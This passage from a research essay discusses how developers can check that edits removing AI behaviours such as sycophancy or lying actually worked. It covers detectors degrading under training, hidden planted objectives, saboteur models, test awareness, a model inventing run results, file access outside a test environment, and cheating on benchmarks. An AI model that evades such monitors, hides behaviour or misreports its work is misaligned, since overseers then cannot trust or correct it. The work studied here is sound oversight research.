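Aether's detectors got worse gradually, so a developer who runs the held-out detector a few times during training can notice a decline, stop, and go back to a version of the model on which the detector still worked. Joshua Clymer, whose proposals helped inspire the experiments, thinks it plausible that making a detection tool completely inaccurate takes many hundreds of updates. If so, occasional checks would usually give some warning.

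However, each check lets the detector influence which version of the model the developer keeps. Suppose the developer saves twenty versions that are all equally dishonest, and the held-out estimate of how often each one lies has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the twenty estimates will be about 5.6 points below the true rate on average. The problem is worse if the developer also changes the training in response to each result, because the detector then becomes a slow training signal.

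One way to limit this is to track d′ on a fixed set of labeled cases during training, and to wait until the end to use the detector to check the model's own behavior. A drop in d′ shows that the detector is getting worse, but doesn't reveal whether the model would pass the check. The developer should decide in advance how far d′ may fall before the run stops.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give a mathematical reason to be strict. They represent what developers want as a large population of requirements, each with its own measure, test cases and passing level, and ask whether success on the training requirements carries over to the rest. Their guarantee applies to a model that is fixed before the evaluation and to requirements drawn fresh and at random. With their simplest method, the number of new requirements that is enough to estimate the gap to within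 ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, is

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is 3,506, with ten examples of each. If the developer uses the result to change the model, they need a new draw for the guarantee to cover the next version. Three or four held-out detectors designed by the same team are not close to a random sample of this size, so the theory is mainly useful here for showing that reusing detectors loses the guarantee.

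Beren Millidge, an AI researcher quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, suggests borrowing from how statisticians correct for multiple comparisons. Developers would scrutinize a model in proportion to how many rounds of fine-tuning it has had. They would also keep some tests that they never train against, and abandon the whole process if a model fails one.

The developer also has to confirm that the held-out signal stayed out of training. After OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally shown some of its graders the models' written reasoning, it looked for effects on the rewards and on the trained models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* accepts that this evidence rules out a huge effect. But an effect on the grader that was too weak for OpenAI's methods to detect could still have made the reasoning much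 less useful as evidence, because small effects can accumulate over many training steps. So a developer can't treat a signal as held out again just because it finds no visible change in the rewards.

### Measuring every detector against the others

Developers could choose held-out detectors with more confidence if they knew which ones fail together. One proposed experiment uses models with planted behaviors, such as the 56 in *AuditBench* (2026), and several methods of finding those behaviors. Researchers would train against one method, then measure how much less often the model shows the behavior and how much worse the other methods become at detecting it. The second measurement has to use only cases where the behavior still occurs. Otherwise, a detector that raises fewer alarms because the model improved would seem to have degraded.

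The full experiment would take 252 training runs, with six methods, the benchmark's 14 behaviors and three runs of each combination. Aether's study is a small version with one behavior. The benchmark also provides weak evidence of spillover. The adversarial training of its models targeted methods that read only text, yet methods that use the models' internals mostly did no better. The evidence is weak because they might have done no better without that training, too.

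In Wong and colleagues' coding task, three held-out judges lost accuracy even though they came from different companies than the judge used in training. There were only three runs, so the intervals are wide. For GLM 5.1, one of the three judges, the loss could be anywhere from 12 to 48 percent. When the researchers trained against each judge in turn, the more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy, although all of them had performed about equally well beforehand. Accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to which detector will stay accurate.

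A theory that predicts when spillover happens would make many of these runs unnecessary. Kaufmann and colleagues divide a reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the written reasoning. They predicted, and then found, that the reasoning becomes less informative when the two parts conflict. For the sales assistant, a bonus for each sale conflicts with a penalty for planning a lie in writing, but not with a reward for clear prose. The coding tasks used by Aether and by Wong and colleagues both contained such a conflict, because the model got a higher reward by hacking if it could avoid the penalty. The training after which fresh probes still worked had no competing reward for harmful answers. This may partly explain the different results, but Kaufmann and colleagues tested their prediction on written reasoning, so applying it to probes is still a guess.

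## Putting together an independent verification

Developers rarely know in advance which detectors will fail together, but they do know how they built each one. For any pair of an edit and a test, they can ask six questions:

1. Examples: did the same texts go into both the edit and the test?
2. Labels or judge: did the same people, model or written definition decide what counts as the behavior?
3. Layer: does the test read activations at the layer where the developer made the edit?
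4. Detector type: do both rely on the same kind of calculation, such as a single direction?
5. Model weights: does the detector read the edited model's activations, or did it start as a copy of that model?
6. Choice of the final model: did this test or its judge help to pick the version that the developer kept?

Each yes answer means there is a way for the edit and the test to go wrong together. Answering no to all six questions doesn't guarantee independence, because feedback spillover can still affect a test that appears to share nothing with the edit.

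### A sycophancy edit as an example

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to stop agreeing with users' mistakes. The developer writes 200 questions and has the assistant answer each one twice, once as a flatterer and once as a frank critic. Judge A, a language model given a one-paragraph definition of sycophancy, picks out the clearest pairs. The developer takes the difference between the mean layer 14 activations for the flattering and frank answers as a steering vector, and subtracts it from the model's activations while the model runs. The developer tries ten strengths and keeps the one that Judge A scores best on the same 200 questions.

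| Test | Examples | Labels or judge | Layer | Detector type | Model weights | Choice of final model | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading along the vector at layer 14 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 5 |
| Fresh linear probe at layer 24, trained on the original pairs | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| Judge A scores answers to the 200 questions | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | 3 |
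| Judge A scores answers to new questions | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | 2 |
| Small neural network at layer 24, trained on new answers labeled by people | no | no | no | no | yes | no | 1 |
| People rate answers to new questions | no | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Answer key for new factual questions on which the user insists on a wrong answer | no | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |

The developer should choose the answer key and the human raters. An answer key can show whether the assistant gives up a correct answer under pressure, but raters are needed to judge whether it praises a bad poem. The raters need their own definition of sycophancy, because using Judge A's would mean their ratings were no longer fully independent of Judge A. The neural network is worth adding if the developer also wants to know whether the activations still encode sycophancy.

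The count is only a rough guide. For example, the table has a "no" for layer 24, but the subtraction at layer 14 also affects layer 24 through the residual stream. A "yes" for the choice of the final model may do more harm than a "yes" for the layer, because the developer has then selected for that judge's mistakes.

The chosen tests should also differ. If the same person writes both sets of questions, both may omit the same situations. Two tests can also pass for the same reason if the model recognizes both as tests. On a benchmark of environments that tempt models to cheat, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of them and averaged about 10 percent, compared with about 30 percent for the next-best model. But it did cheat on a control task that had an exploitable flaw and was not built as a trap. These tentative results suggest that passing many recognizable traps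 may be little better than passing one. At least one test should therefore use material from ordinary conversations.

### What a second test adds

Suppose an edit has a 50 percent chance of having worked, and a test passes 90 percent of successful edits and 20 percent of failed ones. A pass multiplies the odds of success by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which raises the probability that the edit worked to 4.5/5.5, or 82 percent. A pass on a second, independent test with the same pass rates multiplies the odds by 4.5 again.

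| Results | Odds of success | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No test | 1 | 50% |
| One pass | 4.5 | 82% |
| Two passes, independent tests | 20.25 | 95% |
| Two passes, one test copies the other half the time | 7.1 | 88% |
| Two passes, tests that always agree | 4.5 | 82% |
| One pass, plus a pass on a test that every model has learned to pass | 4.5 | 82% |
| One pass and one failure, independent tests | 0.56 | 36% |

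Two good tests will often agree because both respond to whether the edit worked. They are independent in the sense used here if, among failed edits, passing one test doesn't make passing the other more likely, and the same holds among successful edits. If training has taught every model to pass a test, successful and failed edits both pass it 100 percent of the time, so a pass doesn't change the odds that the edit worked.

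For two tests, A and B, the odds after passing both are

odds before × 4.5 × P(pass B | passed A, edit worked) / P(pass B | passed A, edit failed)

A developer can estimate the last probability by running both tests on edits known to have failed. Of 40 such edits, about eight would pass A. If six of those eight also pass B, the estimate is 0.75. If successful edits still pass B 90 percent of the time, passing B multiplies the odds of success by only 1.2 and raises confidence from 82 to 84 percent. Eight cases is a small sample, so a useful estimate requires many more failed edits.

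Prior odds of 50-50 may also be too optimistic. If only one edit in ten works, two independent passes give 69 percent confidence, compared with 95 percent at 50-50 odds.

### Calibrating tests on known cases

The pass rates of 90 and 20 percent have to come from models whose condition the developer already knows. Three kinds are useful.

The developer can check whether the test finds the behavior by running it on a model with the behavior planted, which might be a model trained to agree with users' errors. The developer can also run the test on a model that never had the behavior to measure how often it raises a false alarm. This control should go through similar training on harmless material, so that it differs from the planted model only in the behavior.

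The most informative case is a model in which the developer has only suppressed the behavior. The developer could train the sycophantic model to be frank on one family of prompts, then confirm that it still flatters users on another family or after brief retraining. A failed edit probably resembles a suppressed model more than a freshly planted one, and a test that detects every planted model could still miss every suppressed one. The 20 percent should therefore come from the suppressed models.

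Such models are expensive to make, and testing only a few leaves their pass rate uncertain. If two of ten suppressed models pass, the 95 percent confidence interval for the pass rate is about 3 to 56 percent. If successful edits pass 90 percent of the time and the prior odds are even, confidence that an edit succeeded could then be anywhere from 62 to 97 percent after one pass.

### How often auditors find planted behaviors

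In 2025 Anthropic tested human auditors on a model with a planted objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The developers first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Three of four teams that didn't know the objective found it, according to *AuditBench*, but success depended heavily on access to the training data.

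*AuditBench* repeated this kind of audit on a larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. The researchers planted behaviors with either 3,000 example conversations or 40,000 documents describing the model's behavior. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behavior.

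With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It used another language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text, without the usual chat format. Steering the model toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because steered models often produced false confessions of misbehavior, which the agent then pursued.

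The models' training affected success as much as the tools did. The average success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It was 22.2 percent for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger kind. If a developer treated an unsuccessful search as a pass, 49 percent of the easiest models and 78 percent of the hardest would pass despite still having the behavior. If the developer began with 50 percent confidence that an edit had worked, and a successful edit always passed, a pass would raise that confidence to only 67 percent for the easiest models and 56 percent for the hardest.

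These rates probably understate how well a developer could do when checking a removal, because the agent had to work out what the behavior was. *AuditBench* finds that coming up with the right hypothesis is harder than checking it. When the agent investigated models that cheated by hard-coding answers to tests, one tool pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A developer who has just tried to remove hard-coding would know to test for it.

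However, planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. According to the benchmark paper, narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a behavior that emerges in ordinary training may be more spread out. This objection is more serious because, even among planted behaviors, the detection rate was 22 percent for one way of planting them and 51 percent for another. A developer should therefore plant the behavior in several ways and use the lowest detection rate. The developer can also run the test on the unedited model, which acquired the behavior without anyone planting it, but this won't show whether the test would detect a natural behavior that an edit had only suppressed.

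### A blind audit with harmless controls

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations, and a human auditor who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results.

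The auditor identified all five correctly. The automated agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost in its averages and overall summaries. The auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

The averages failed partly because the harmless models also behaved erratically, more so than the version of Claude that Anthropic had released. If the sabotaging models had been compared with the released version, the automated scores alone would have identified all of them. Comparing them with an unusually well-behaved model would therefore have made the automated audit look much better than it was.

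The audit found all three saboteurs, but at 95 percent confidence its detection rate could be as low as 37 percent. Treutlein and colleagues also didn't train the saboteurs to hide, so the result applies to open sabotage and doesn't show how well the audit would work on a model whose training had suppressed the behavior.

### How Anthropic corroborated readings of Claude Opus 4.6

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates activations into text that people can read. It has two parts, each a language model that starts as a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation h and writes a short explanation z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to recover h. Training makes the average of

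‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

as small as possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

The NLA's training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true explanations. For a poem about a rabbit, one explanation quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the poem. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. A reader can check claims about the text against the text, but claims about the model's reasoning need another kind of evidence. Anthropic used other methods to check what the NLA suggested about Claude Opus 4.6, both before the model's release and in later research.

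| Reading from the NLA | How the researchers checked it | What the check shares with the NLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An early version answered English prompts in Russian because it represented the user as a Russian speaker | They found training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers | Nothing |
| The model reported its own answer of 491 when a rigged tool returned 492 | They traced which features of the activations influenced the answer | The model's activations |
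| The model gave an even number when asked for an odd one because its instructions rewarded even numbers | They replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the explanations and used the change as a steering vector | The activations and the NLA, which supplied the vector |
| The model suspected a test without saying so | They made prompts more or less like tests and measured suspicion again | The NLA, which took both measurements |

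The training data is the most independent evidence in the table, because it exists whether or not the NLA is right. The steering check uses a vector from the NLA, but its result is an odd or even number, which can be scored without a judge. Steering with that vector produced more odd numbers than steering with a random one. However, the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

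The researchers took 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response as suspicious of being tested if the explanation of any of those tokens mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of responses were flagged. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Two of 50 transcripts of real coding work were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. These comparisons support using the measure to rank situations, but not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

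The NLA can also miss suspicion that the model states in writing. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA found suspicion less often than the model stated it, because the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed the relevant passages. Finding nothing in a sample of tokens is therefore weak evidence that something is absent.

A whole audit can also miss a planted objective. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AI auditors examining the model with the planted reward-model objective identified it 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one. This is a clear improvement, especially as the auditors had no access to the training data that had planted the objective, but at least 85 percent of the audits with an NLA still missed it. The results also depended on the layer. An NLA trained just before the middle of the network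 produced terms related to the objective, while the output of one trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not the objective behind them.

Starting the NLA as a copy of the audited model helped in the audit, because the copy already contained the planted knowledge and the NLA could describe it. This could be a weakness when checking an edited model. If the edit trained the model never to mention something, the verbalizer may start with the same tendency. A developer could instead start the NLA from a copy made before the edit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. Changes in the model's representations could still make an older NLA misread the edited model.

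### What system cards disclose

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes how the company tried to keep its alignment tests separate from training. Except where noted, the tests didn't share tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with training, and many covered behavior that training didn't directly target.

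This partly answers the six questions, mainly the one about examples, but it doesn't list individual detectors. To judge how independent an NLA or a probe was, a reader would need to know whether its scores were used in a reward, filtered the training data or influenced which version Anthropic released. Anthropic tested the model throughout the later stages of training, so the results could have affected the data filtering or the choice of release even if no test was part of the reward.

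Anthropic used an NLA to look for differences between what the model wrote and what its activations represented. A Claude-based investigator examined transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, and all the activations came from an early version of the model. The results can help explain known problems, but they can't show how common such problems are in the released model or reveal any that the monitoring missed.

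In one example, the model could not run code, yet it reported that its second strategy for a computer game had won "decisively" in its runs. The NLA's explanations described the runs as invented. The transcript alone proves that the claim was false, but the conclusion that the model represented it as false depends on the NLA. Anthropic similarly used interpretability to argue that the earlier Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions broke the rules.

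The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives scores based on internal readings. As cheema explains, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. The 43 percent of transcripts mentioned earlier scored 6 or more, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. These figures exclude awareness that the judge didn't connect to a choice, because it scores below 6. In cheema's view, the card's wording and incomplete results leave the overall frequency of test awareness unclear.

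Verification is also less independent when Claude models assess Claude models. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of bad behavior 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Even without favoritism, two checks that share a judge could miss the same kinds of problem. As an experiment, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the whole alignment assessment, with access to many internal messages.

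Outside testers have found problems that Anthropic's own tests missed. One partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its test environment, then discovered that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal evaluations did not catch this or several recent cybersecurity incidents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviews documents rather than testing the models. It compares Anthropic's reporting with earlier system cards and with those of OpenAI and Google.

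### What a verification report should state

A report on a removal should begin with the claim and the tests that the developer fixed before seeing any results, including the questions, scoring rules, number of runs and passing scores. Otherwise the developer can choose the tests that make the edit look good. With five independent tests like those in the earlier calculation, a failed edit has a 67 percent chance of passing at least one. Learning only that an edit passed at least one of the five would raise confidence that it worked from 50 to 60 percent, while learning that it passed a single test chosen in advance would raise it to 82 percent.

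For each detector, the report should answer the six questions and list every use, including accidental ones. It should say whether the detector's score entered a loss or reward, filtered data, stopped a training run or helped to choose a version, and how many versions the developer tried. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this kind of detail about the AI grader for their audits. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grader's instructions until its grades agreed with theirs, and then froze it for all the runs. Its agreement on those 22 reports isn't an independent measure of its accuracy, because they were used to tune it.

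Baselines should include the unedited model and the known cases used for calibration. For the sycophancy edit, they should also include a random vector of the same length. The test should include questions on which the user is right, because an assistant that contradicts everyone would score perfectly on questions where the user is always wrong.

The report should include failed tests even if the developer later fixed the problem. An edit that passes one test and fails an independent one has a 36 percent chance of having worked, but someone who read only about the pass would put the chance at 82 percent. If the developer changes the edit after a failure, the report should describe both versions, and the second should be tested with new questions.

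The report should name the people who ran each test and state whether they worked for the developer, what access they had, and whether they knew which model had been edited. It should also state who could leave a result out.

The conclusion should cover only what was tested. Suppose outside testers give the sycophancy model 600 factual questions on which the user insists on a wrong answer. The unedited model abandons the right answer 210 times and the edited model 12 times. The testers can conclude that, on questions like these, turning on the steering vector reduces how often the model gives in from 35 percent to about 2 percent (95 percent interval roughly 1 to 3.5 percent). They can't conclude that the sycophancy is gone from the model, because steering doesn't change the weights and the old behavior would return if someone ran the model without the vector.
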